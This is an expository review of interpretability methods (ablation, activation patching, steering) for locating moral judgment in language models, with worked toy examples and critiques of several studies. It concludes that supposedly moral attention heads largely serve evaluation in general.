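An intervention can show that a model uses moral information, which a probe can't. But ablation, patching and steering answer different questions, and the same part can look essential in one test and irrelevant in another. Imagine a model with four parts, A to D, whose outputs are the numbers a to d. Asked whether the act in a sentence is wrong, it answers Yes if

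c · (a + b + d) > 0.5

and No otherwise. Heads A and B both carry moral information from the verb to the end of the sentence, so a and b are each 1 for "She betrayed the woman" and 0 for "She greeted the woman". Part C always outputs 1, and the model needs it to answer Yes to any question at all. Part D has a connection to the answer but always outputs 0. The model can also check spelling, for which it uses C and none of the other three parts. Half of the correct answers to each kind of question are Yes, so a model that always answers No scores 50 percent.

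| Part | Moral accuracy after removal | Spelling accuracy after removal | Copy from "greeted" into "betrayed" | Copy from "betrayed" into "greeted" | Add 1 during "greeted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | Still Yes | No becomes Yes | No becomes Yes |
| B | 100% | 100% | Still Yes | No becomes Yes | No becomes Yes |
| A and B | 50% | 100% | Yes becomes No | No becomes Yes | No becomes Yes |
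| C | 50% | 50% | Still Yes | Still No | Still No |
| D | 100% | 100% | Still Yes | Still No | No becomes Yes |

Ablation tests whether the model needs a part. Removing head A alone doesn't affect moral judgment because head B supplies the same information, and the same is true of removing B alone, but removing both ruins it. If accuracy survives an ablation, the model can do without that part while the rest is intact, but the part may still be contributing. If accuracy falls, the model needs something the part supplies, though that may have nothing to do with morality. Removing C ruins moral judgment as thoroughly as removing both heads, and only the spelling test distinguishes the two cases.

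Patching tests whether a difference between two texts passes through a particular part of the model. Part C outputs 1 for both sentences, so copying its output from one to the other changes nothing, even though the model can't answer Yes without it. A failed patch therefore isn't evidence that the model can do without the part. When heads are redundant, the result also depends on which way the output is copied. Copying only head A's output from the "betrayed" sentence can turn the "greeted" answer into Yes, but copying it the other way can't turn the "betrayed" answer into No, because head B still outputs 1.

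Steering tests whether a push is enough to change the answer. Pushing D works as well as pushing A, even though D plays no role in the model's ordinary answers. If steering changes the answer, a route exists from that place to the output, but the model may not normally use it. If steering fails, there may be no such route, or the push may have been too weak, in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

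### What replaces the missing part

Researchers can ablate a part of a network by replacing its output with zero (*zero ablation*), with its average output over a set of reference texts (*mean ablation*), or with its output on another text chosen at random (*resample ablation*). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes all three as total ablations, unlike adding noise, which removes only some of the information.

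Suppose a head outputs 5 when an act is right and 7 when it is wrong, and later layers treat anything above 6 as wrong. Replacing the output with its average, 6, removes this information. Resampling replaces it with 5 or 7 at random, so half of the texts get the opposite signal. Replacing it with zero, which is far below 5, biases the later layers toward "right" more strongly than any real text would. All three replacements lower accuracy to 50 percent. With zeros, though, a researcher who tested only wrong acts would report that moral judgment had collapsed completely, and one who tested only right acts would report no damage.

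Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this as a formula. If v is the replacement value, its dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the part's outputs for two matched texts, and Δ is its output for the other text minus its output for the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the other text's signal. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of 6 for right acts and −6 for wrong ones. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average over a balanced set of texts, but not for every pair, and pairs with a small contrast can get a very large dose.

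Replacing a component's output with zeros can also disrupt later components that weren't trained on such inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more of a model's components had to be kept to preserve its performance when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. Mean and resample ablation tend to agree more closely. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined heads that continue sequences, such as from Monday to Tuesday, and the figure for that behaviour was 27 percent with averages and 30 percent with resampling.

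In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for "moral neurons". They gave several models pairs of statements that took opposite sides on a question, such as whether society owes shelter to homeless people. They called a neuron moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60 percent of pairs and the average difference passed a small threshold. They then set these neurons' activations to zero and used a linear probe to score the models' responses for moral content. Some models wrote less empathetic and more neutral text after the researchers zeroed the neurons they had linked to care.

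Strong interventions on some of the sanctity neurons also made the text less coherent. Schacht and Lanquillon noticed that these neurons overlapped with patterns in punctuation and sentence structure, and concluded that moral circuits do not work in isolation. They may be right, but setting neurons to zero can cause the same damage by disturbing later layers. Repeating the experiment using their average values instead would help to separate the two explanations. The online summary gives no effect sizes and no comparison with an equal number of random neurons. The selection rule is also lenient. With 40 pairs, a neuron that favoured either side at random would reach 55 percent nearly a third of the time, though the threshold on size would exclude some of these. A model can also condemn cruelty in a neutral tone, so less empathetic wording does not show that its verdict has changed.

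### When other parts make up for the loss

Ablation is easier to interpret in a model that only makes moral choices. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model predicted 77 percent of the choices in scenarios it had not seen. They then extracted the model's weight for each type of character, with a man counting as 1, and labeled each scenario by which group had the higher total. A learned mask selected 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block as the ones that carry this label.

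The full model agreed with the labels in 92.1 percent of 350,000 test scenarios, and in 90.8 percent without the 45 neurons. Always choosing the more common side would have scored 77.7 percent, so removing the neurons reduced the model's 14.4-point margin over that baseline by about 8 percent. Removing 45 random neurons had almost no effect. Yet when only the original 45 neurons contributed to the block's output, a simple classifier could recover the label from that output 95 percent of the time. A part of the network can therefore hold almost all of the readable information and account for little of the behaviour.

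The random control makes it unlikely that the 1.2-point drop is simply the effect of removing 45 neurons, whichever they are, but it doesn't show what these neurons do. The labels come from the model's own weights, so the test measures agreement with a summary of the model, not with people's choices. The model was also trained only on dilemmas, so there is no other task for comparison. The neurons may simply compare two weighted totals. If the same network developed similar neurons when trained to pick the more valuable of two baskets of fruit, it would be wrong to call them moral neurons.

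The remaining 92 percent of the margin could come from parts that already produce most of it in the intact model, or from parts that compensate once the 45 neurons are removed. Researchers call the second possibility *self-repair*. The standard example is GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help produce the right name, "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

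Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more a part matters once the main parts are gone:

growth = (effect of removing the part after the main parts are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

In the four-part model, removing B doesn't reduce performance at first but reduces it by 50 points once A is gone, so B's growth is 50. Removing C reduces performance by 50 points either way, so its growth is 0. The score is therefore high for B, the backup, and zero for C, the part that everything needs. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head had a 94 percent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 67 percent under the best score that used only the intact model.

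To rule out the possibility that the backups respond to any damage, Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal harmed the model's answers about as much. The known backups then ranked above other heads only 40 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, so they seem to compensate for the original three heads in particular.

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently. They argue that many of the compensating parts are already pushing against the main signal before an ablation and push less when the signal weakens, rather than switching on afterward. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for an answer, a later *counterweight* subtracts 4 in response, and everything else adds 3, for a total of 9. Removing the neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls to 3. The ablation therefore shows a loss of 6, although the neuron was adding 10.

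They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded in proportion to the strength of the main signal, and 52 of these worked against it. The evidence covers one task, with answers read at a single token. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights of this kind, so some of the others may be true backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both mechanisms in another small model, Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

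Either mechanism could make the 45 moral neurons look less important than they are. Goel and colleagues' model is small enough for researchers to check this. They could remove the 45 neurons, measure how much the contribution of every other neuron and head grows, and then also remove the ones whose contribution grew most.

### Parts that everything needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. None of the tasks concerns morality. Each circuit consists of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that an automatic method ranks highest for a task. Removing a task's circuit usually did much more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. By the usual standard, this result shows that the circuit is responsible for the task.

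They then removed the other tasks' circuits. With one ranking method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which resemble part C in the imaginary model. A comparison with random parts therefore tests whether the chosen parts are important, but not whether they are specific to the task. Even if removing a set of "moral" heads reduces accuracy on a moral task much more than removing random heads, those heads could be just as useful for addition.

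The choice of ranking method also mattered more than the choice of task. Two circuits for the same task, found by different methods, shared 23 percent of their combined parts, while circuits for two different tasks, both found by the first method, shared 56 percent. Smaller units gave more specific results, since removing a task's own neurons reduced performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of each example's circuit, which makes it harder to identify a single set of neurons for a task.

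Even damage that affects only one task can mislead. In the 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip starting three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for all three games, many for none, and others for only one, so some seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong.

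The chip has no transistor dedicated to one game. Each transistor does a small piece of general work, such as helping to add two numbers, and disabling it stops a single game if only that game relies on that work. Removing part of a network can mislead in the same way. Suppose an attention head handles the word "not", and a researcher's moral prompts include sentences like "She did not keep her promise" while the prompts about manners contain no negations. Removing the head would harm only the moral answers, and adding more control tasks would expose the problem only if some of them also needed negation.

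### Pushing a model toward a value

Steering and scaling experiments usually report much larger effects than ablation. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four broad groups of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation (tradition and security) and self-enhancement. They told a model to adopt a value or its opposite and answer questions about everyday situations. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if how often it was active differed by at least 3 percentage points between the two instructions. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B qualified.

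Su and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the neurons that favour a value by 1 + δγ, where δ is the difference in how often the neuron is active and γ is a strength set to 2. They also removed all positive activity from the neurons that favour the opposite value. An AI judge rated how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers scored 4.68 for openness to change after the edit and 2.21 after the reverse edit. For conservation, the scores were 4.15 and 1.86. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, so the effect does not depend on the wording of one dataset.

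For comparison, they edited the same number of random neurons, between 10 and 50 per value, and the scores hardly changed. This control is imperfect because it matches the number of neurons but not the size of the change. Many random neurons may be inactive on a given text, so multiplying their activations has no effect. Random neurons that are as active as the selected ones would be a better comparison. Testing the boost and the cut separately would also help. A neuron with a δ of 5 percent gets a boost of only 10 percent, so much of the effect may come from silencing the opposing neurons.

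The instructions asked the model to take on the value's perspective, tone and attitude all at once, so the neurons might control a way of speaking rather than the value itself. Su and colleagues checked the quality of the text when they chose the 3 percent threshold, but did not test whether the edited models could still reason or get facts right.

*Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) steers Llama-3-8B-Instruct using 284 minimal pairs of prompts, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, Liga and Yu took the difference between the two prompts' feed-forward outputs at the last token and added it, at a chosen strength, in ten layers of the model. They then measured how far the model's preference moved between approving and disapproving words. To calibrate the measure, they steered neutral prompts about topics such as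 the weather and geography, and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting shifts, 0.078 logits.

Of the 284 pairs, 57 (20 percent) passed the threshold in the expected direction at a strength of 1.2, but only 10 (3.5 percent) did at 1.0. That is below the 5 percent of neutral shifts that exceed the threshold by definition, so the result depends on the highest strength. Liga and Yu set the threshold with strengths of at most 1.0, so neutral prompts might also have passed it more often at 1.2.

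When Liga and Yu steered only five neurons in each of two late layers, they counted any shift of more than 0.039 logits as a "flip". That is half the earlier threshold, and such a shift need not change the verdict. By this measure, steering appeared to work far better. All 284 pairs flipped, and all of them flipped back when Liga and Yu reversed the push. But they had also tested each neuron in advance and reversed its push if it moved the preference the wrong way, so almost any neuron with some influence on the output should succeed. The result needs to be compared with random neurons adjusted the same way, and Liga and Yu list random directions among the tests they have yet to run.

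In a test for side effects, the steered model wrote exactly the same words as it did without steering in all 852 trials on neutral prompts. This is reassuring about large side effects, but the test is much coarser than the one for moral prompts. For example, "Paris" can remain the most likely answer about the capital of France even if its score drops by far more than 0.039.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to make a model reason either from consequences (utilitarianism) or from duties (deontology) by blocking a signal inside it instead of adding one. First they found attention heads whose output predicts the labels for both frameworks in the ETHICS benchmark. Then they found feed-forward neurons whose weights point in the same direction as the model's output weights for the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". To favour utilitarianism, they recomputed the neurons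 associated only with "deontology" as if the heads shared by both frameworks had produced no output, and left the rest of the layer unchanged.

They tested the edit on 495 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. They measured the probability that the model would continue "From a" with "utilitarianism", as a share of the combined probability of the two words.

| Model | Unedited | Edited toward utilitarianism | Edited toward deontology |
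|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six edits worked as intended, and most of the shifts were large. The exception was the edit meant to move Vicuna toward utilitarianism, which moved it 20 points toward deontology. Yuan and colleagues call this reversal a milder response, but it suggests that the selected neurons don't have the role in Vicuna that the method assigns to them.

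The larger difficulty is that the same two words are used both to identify the neurons and to measure whether editing them worked. Editing neurons that align with "deontology" may mainly make the model less likely to write "deontology". Yuan and colleagues had people check whether the model's justification fitted the framework it had named, and they judged that it did in 81 percent of sampled answers from Llama and 85 percent from Vicuna. But each answer names the framework first, and a model that has just written "From a deontological perspective" will probably go on to discuss duties, whatever caused it to write that phrase. Asking the model what the person should do, without naming either framework, would show whether the edit changes its moral conclusions.

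The paper's criterion for a "branch point" is also less selective than the term suggests. A layer qualified if the frameworks shared at least one head and their two sets of neurons were not identical. The neurons unique to one framework made up roughly 15 to 26 percent of a layer on average. The table compares the edited models only with unedited ones, so it can't show whether blocking the same heads' input to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have had a similar effect.

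### A patch that creates its own route

Patching a single direction in a hidden state or a feed-forward block can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't use, even though it seems more precise than patching the whole state or block. Suppose a part's activity consists of two numbers, and only the second can affect the answer. The activity is (1, 0) for "betrayed" and (−1, 0) for "greeted", so only the first number distinguishes the sentences. Copying the whole activity from "betrayed" into "greeted" gives (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the answer stays the same.

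Now suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two sentences differ along that direction, because their first numbers differ. The patched activity is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The patch has turned a difference that doesn't affect the model's answer into a signal that the model never normally produces.

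Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a real case in GPT-2 small's name task. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Patching the entire block, which includes that direction, increased it by 8 percent. Most of the difference between the prompts lay in a component with no path to the output, and the patch used that difference to activate a dormant component. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the conclusion, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

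A follow-up, *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), explains why the problem is hard to detect. Such a patch never changes the activity by more than the natural difference between the two states. In the example, the change has a length of √2, about 1.4, while the original states are 2 apart. Checking for unusually large activity would therefore not reveal the problem. Comparing the patch's effect with that of patching the whole part is more useful, but a mismatch doesn't prove an illusion. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than the whole state at the same place, which could happen if the rest of the state has the opposite effect.

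Moral directions need this comparison too, especially when researchers choose them for their effect on the answer. Reblitz-Richardson made it when he tested sixteen moral directions in OLMo-3, measuring their effect as a share of the full patch's effect.

### The best place to edit

Knowing where a model stores or uses information may not show where to change it. In the 2023 paper *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that seemed to store particular facts, then edited the facts at various layers. The tracing results did not help them choose the best layer for replacing a fact, and some edits worked well in layers that tracing had not singled out. They also tried several variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing was informative for only one variant, and even there, which layer was edited predicted success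 far better than the tracing result did.

The four-part model makes this less surprising. Adding 1 to D would make the model call every act wrong, even though D normally plays no role in its moral judgments. An edit can succeed at any place that reliably affects the output, including one the model doesn't use to judge acts.

In Yuan and colleagues' study, the best layer for steering a model between the same two ethical frameworks depended on how they had made the directions. With directions from prompts that named a framework, the best layer was 27 in Llama and 31 in Vicuna. With directions from the models whose routes they had blocked, it was 17 and 15. This dependence on method makes "the layer that controls ethical reasoning" a poor description of any of these layers.

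Goel and colleagues propose an edit that has this problem. They associate bias against criminals with one head in the first layer of their Moral Machine model, and suggest reducing the bias by fixing that head's attention weights. But they identified the head by how strongly its attention varied with the bias, without intervening on it. The head may contribute to the bias, or it may only reflect a distinction already present in the characters' embeddings. A quick test would be to fix its weights and count how often the model still sacrifices the criminal.

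### Choosing the comparison

Random parts are the most common control, and they rule out more when they closely match the chosen ones. Li and Subramani matched the number and type of parts, since losing a whole feed-forward block usually matters more than losing one head. Konrad and colleagues matched their random heads in Gemma by layer. Gong and colleagues went furthest, searching 5,000 random sets for those that did as much damage as the original three heads. For steering, a random direction should have the same length as the moral one, and the researcher should have the same freedom to choose its sign and strength.

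Removing several parts together addresses redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two runs per candidate on each set of prompts, plus two shared runs, because it starts from parts that researchers already suspect. It won't find the main parts if the first search missed them. That could easily happen with two equally good heads, because removing either one alone has little effect. A search should therefore also use patching, which can detect each head separately when the copying goes in the right direction.

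Selecting the highest-scoring heads can also exaggerate their effects. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of 1,000 heads on moral verdicts, and none has any real effect. Because of random measurement error, the ten highest-scoring heads will average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero on those prompts, but they should average close to zero on new ones. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by using 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 different ones to test it. Liga and Yu chose the best steering strength on the same pairs they used to report its success, and they acknowledge that this can inflate the result.

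Liga and Yu produced their 284 prompt pairs from a smaller set of contrasts by swapping "morally" for "ethically", inserting "is generally" or adding an opening such as "In general". Splitting the pairs at random would not have been enough, because near-copies of the same sentence would end up in both halves. Keeping every version of an act, such as "Lying to save lives", in one half and testing on acts that appear only in the other would show whether the chosen strength works beyond the sentences used to choose it.

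## Are the located parts specific to morality?

A head that changes the answer to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the prompt's moral subject, to its request to judge someone's action (by whatever standard), or just to its last word, "morally". Liga and colleagues designed their study to tell these possibilities apart. Each would produce a different result when the subject of a prompt and the word "morally" vary separately.

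| If the head responds to | With "morally" in the prompt | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | It matters more for moral verdicts than for verdicts on manners or taste | It still matters more for moral verdicts |
| Judgment by any norm | It matters equally for morals, manners and taste | It still matters equally for all of them |
| The word "morally" | It matters equally whatever the prompt is about | It hardly matters |

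The first two rows roughly match the positions that Turiel and Haidt took about people.

### Mocking a child, forgetting a tent

The study rests on 227 minimal pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | *Comforting* or *mocking* a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | *Inspecting* or *forgetting* the tent before the first camping trip |
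| Etiquette | 22 | *Greeting* or *avoiding* the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | *Trimming* or *hacking* the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | *Verifying* or *trusting* a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of *steady rain* or *severe drought* |

Like the moral pairs, the four kinds after the first involve judging what someone did, but by a standard other than morality. They use the same four sentence patterns, with edits of about the same size in about the same place. In the descriptive pairs, one version is better, but nobody's conduct is being judged.

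An AI model drafted the pairs, so Liga and colleagues had people check them. Five annotators, who didn't know which kind each pair was meant to be, picked the better version and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions depended on each standard. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and the intended class (moral, another norm, or no norm). This removed 15 of 242 pairs. The remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for pairs about other norms.

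Every phrase appeared with two endings, "is morally" and "is". Each prompt began with the same two sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad, because a model would otherwise rarely follow a bare "is" with a word like "good" or "wrong". The verdict is again the probability of approving words minus that of disapproving ones, and the *gap* is the verdict on the better version minus the verdict on the worse one.

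The researchers tested seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their hypotheses, their main analyses and how they would interpret each possible result.

### Dividing up the effect

Liga and colleagues had chosen the heads under test in an earlier search. They patched every head in each model, using 73 older moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls, and kept the ten whose effects were largest on the moral pairs relative to the controls. Most researchers would call these ten the model's moral heads.

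To compare a head's role across pairs, they convert its effect into a share. If eᵢₕ is the change in the verdict on pair i when they copy head h's output from the better version into the worse one, then

shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|

where the sum runs over all heads k in the model. Here is how this works for an imaginary model with four heads.

| Head | Effect on a moral pair | Share | Effect on an etiquette pair | Share |
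|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |
| B | 0.10 | 25% | 0.05 | 25% |
| C | 0.06 | 15% | 0.03 | 15% |
| D | 0.04 | 10% | 0.02 | 10% |

Every head has twice as much effect on the moral pair as on the etiquette pair, so comparing raw effects would make all four look specific to morality. But each head's share of the total effect is the same for both pairs. Dividing head A's share on the moral pair by its share on the etiquette pair therefore gives a ratio of 1. If A's effect on the etiquette pair were only 0.02, its share there would be 0.02 / 0.12, or 17 percent, and the ratio would be 3, which would be evidence that A is specific to morality.

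A head's share only describes how its effect compares with those of other heads on the same pair. It isn't the fraction of the verdict that the head accounts for, because the effects of single heads don't sum to the total effect when heads are redundant. The formula also ignores direction, so a head that pushes toward the wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes equally hard toward the right answer.

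### How an ordinary part comes to look moral

The problem with raw effects occurred in Llama-3.2-1B, where 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the older moral pairs than on the controls. Averaged over all heads, the effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs, so nearly any head would have passed the test. The top head's effect was 4.6 times as large on moral pairs, but its share was only 2.4 times as large.

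Much of that apparent specificity came from poorly matched controls. The older controls were about matters such as the weather in Paris, ended in phrases like "is typically", and used different answer words from the moral pairs. In a pilot, Liga and colleagues replaced them with pairs about other norms that ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words as the moral pairs. With these new controls, the average effect on moral pairs was 1.03 times the average effect on controls. The pilot can't show which change mattered, but it shows that moral content was not needed to explain the original difference.

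The researchers could identify the cause for sparse autoencoder features. They took 91 features that separated moral from neutral prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, swapped the last words of the prompts, and measured the features' average activation.

| Subject of the prompt | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

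The features were far more active for neutral subjects with the word "morally" than for moral subjects without it. A researcher who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would have reported 91 moral features.

Testing heads on the same pairs used to select them adds another bias, because it counts lucky scores twice. Statisticians call this "double dipping", and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces concern about it back to at least the 1940s. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who sort neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones have become more active. Noise alone could produce this result, since some neurons were quiet only by chance. Liga and colleagues reported specificity ratios of about 18 and 20 for features in an early analysis that they later dropped. The ratios fell to 1.9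 and 1.5 in a version that accounted for selection.

Testing on new pairs removes the bias that comes from chance, but some bias remains. Suppose one head handles the word "child", and children appear more often in moral pairs than in pairs about tents and hedges. A search on moral pairs will tend to select this head, and the head will also carry a larger share on new moral pairs, even though it doesn't respond to morality. Any two sets of phrases differ in ways like this. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads carried a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms.

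To address this, the researchers also selected heads using pairs about other norms and measured how much those heads favoured new pairs of that kind. The results would suggest that some heads respond to morality only if the heads selected using moral pairs favoured new moral pairs by a larger margin.

### The same heads for theft and bad manners

On the new pairs, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral verdicts as for verdicts based on other norms. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an interval between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specificity, and an interval entirely above 1.5 as a strong moral preference.

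| How the prompt asks for a verdict | Share on moral pairs divided by share on other norms | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences, then "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 |
| Two opening sentences, then "is" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| "Is morally" alone | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| "Is socially" alone | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 |
| "Is" alone | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
| A question whether the phrase is good or bad | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

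(The first two rows are the planned tests, with 97.5 percent intervals. The others have 95 percent intervals, and the last two use a logarithmic version of the verdict because a bare "is" gives the answer words very little probability.)

When "morally" stands alone, the heads lean slightly toward moral pairs, but most of this lean remains when "socially" is used instead. The heads also do not seem to respond only to the word "morally", since without it they still carried four to five times the share carried by ten random heads.

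The pooled result is more certain than the result for any one model. With "morally", individual models' ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22, and only 8 of the 14 models had intervals entirely within the band. Without it, the ratios ranged from 0.70 to 1.08, and only 5 models had intervals entirely within the band. No model came close to a strong moral preference, but a modest one in a single model is hard to rule out.

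Brain studies that compared cheating on a test to drinking coffee with a spoon could not separate morality from seriousness. In this study, annotators had rated how much worse one version of each pair was than the other. When the researchers compared only pairs with the same rating, the ratios were 0.99 with "morally" and 0.90 without it, so differences in seriousness do not explain the result.

The original search may still have found the wrong heads, because its controls were descriptive. So the researchers searched again, choosing ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and testing them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, while heads chosen on other norms favoured other norms by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. The researchers also selected heads that had a larger share on moral pairs than on other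 norms. On new pairs, those heads favoured moral content by factors of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt. When the same procedure was used to separate two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two, it gave factors of 0.9 to 1.7. Morality therefore stood out from other norms no more than, say, prudence and etiquette stood out from taste and evidence.

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the ten heads by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages and measuring how much of the gap disappeared.

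| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | 23% | 28% | 25% |
| Without "morally" | 18% | 21% | 14% |

These are medians over the 14 models. Removing ten random heads reduced the gap by about 1 percent on average. Removing the supposedly moral heads reduced the gap at least as much for other norms as for moral pairs. In 10 of the 14 models, it reduced the moral gap more than removing any of 20 random sets. Two of the others, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, lost the whole gap when the researchers replaced almost any ten heads, so their results show little about the supposedly moral ones.

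The researchers also tested the heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios that they had not written themselves. These came from the ETHICS benchmark and included "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" (acceptable) and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms" (unacceptable). Removing the ten heads reduced the gap between the two groups' average verdicts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. But the models could still tell the groups apart. In one version of the prompt, the chance that a model rated a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one fell only from 90 to 86 percent. The test shows that the models need the heads for moral verdicts, but it doesn't show that they also use them for other judgments, because all the scenarios are moral.

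"Judgment by any norm" is too narrow a description of these heads, which seem to serve evaluation in general and to carry somewhat less of it when no person is involved. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on the norm pairs than on the descriptive ones. That difference could reflect the judgment of conduct, but it could also reflect the presence of people, because the norm pairs were about people and the descriptive pairs were about things, such as harvests and strawberries. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote 58 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt did not include "morally", the heads' share on these new pairs was the same as on the norm pairs. When it did, about half of the difference remained.

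### Where the verdict forms

These heads mainly supply information that later parts of the network use. Their direct contribution to the final scores of the answer words was only about 2 percent of the total. At the last token, they gave 28 percent of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15 percent for the average head, and they attended more than average to the words that differed between the two versions. They divided their attention in almost the same way for moral pairs and pairs about other norms.

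To find the depth at which a verdict forms, Liga and colleagues copied the last token's whole hidden state from the better version into the worse one, layer by layer, and looked for the first layer where this recovered half of the gap. The median across models was 53 percent of the way through the network without the word "morally" and 67 percent with it. In a 32-layer model, adding the word would move the verdict from about layer 17 to layer 21.

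Whether the pairs concerned morality or other norms made hardly any difference to the layer at which half of the gap had appeared. Without "morally" in the prompts, that layer was the same for both kinds of pair in 11 of the 14 models. With the word, it was the same in seven models and adjacent in six of the other seven. Someone who tested only moral prompts ending in "morally" could easily mistake an effect of the wording for the depth of moral judgment.

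Moral verdicts also mostly share their neurons and directions with verdicts about other norms. When a phrase changed from its better to its worse version, late-layer neurons shifted similarly for moral pairs and for other norms (correlations of 0.70 to 0.94). The direction from unacceptable to acceptable, computed separately for moral pairs and for other norms, was also similar (cosine 0.72 to 0.94 at three-quarters of the depth). Adding a shared version of this direction made verdicts more favourable for every kind of pair in all 14 models.

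Experiments on tasks unrelated to morality make these results less surprising. The circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks that Li and Subramani found for tasks such as addition were hardly task-specific either. In one Llama model, all six of their tasks shared 17 parts, made up of 14 feed-forward blocks and 3 heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Parts at this level usually turn out not to be specific, which could mean that they are too large to reveal specialisation.

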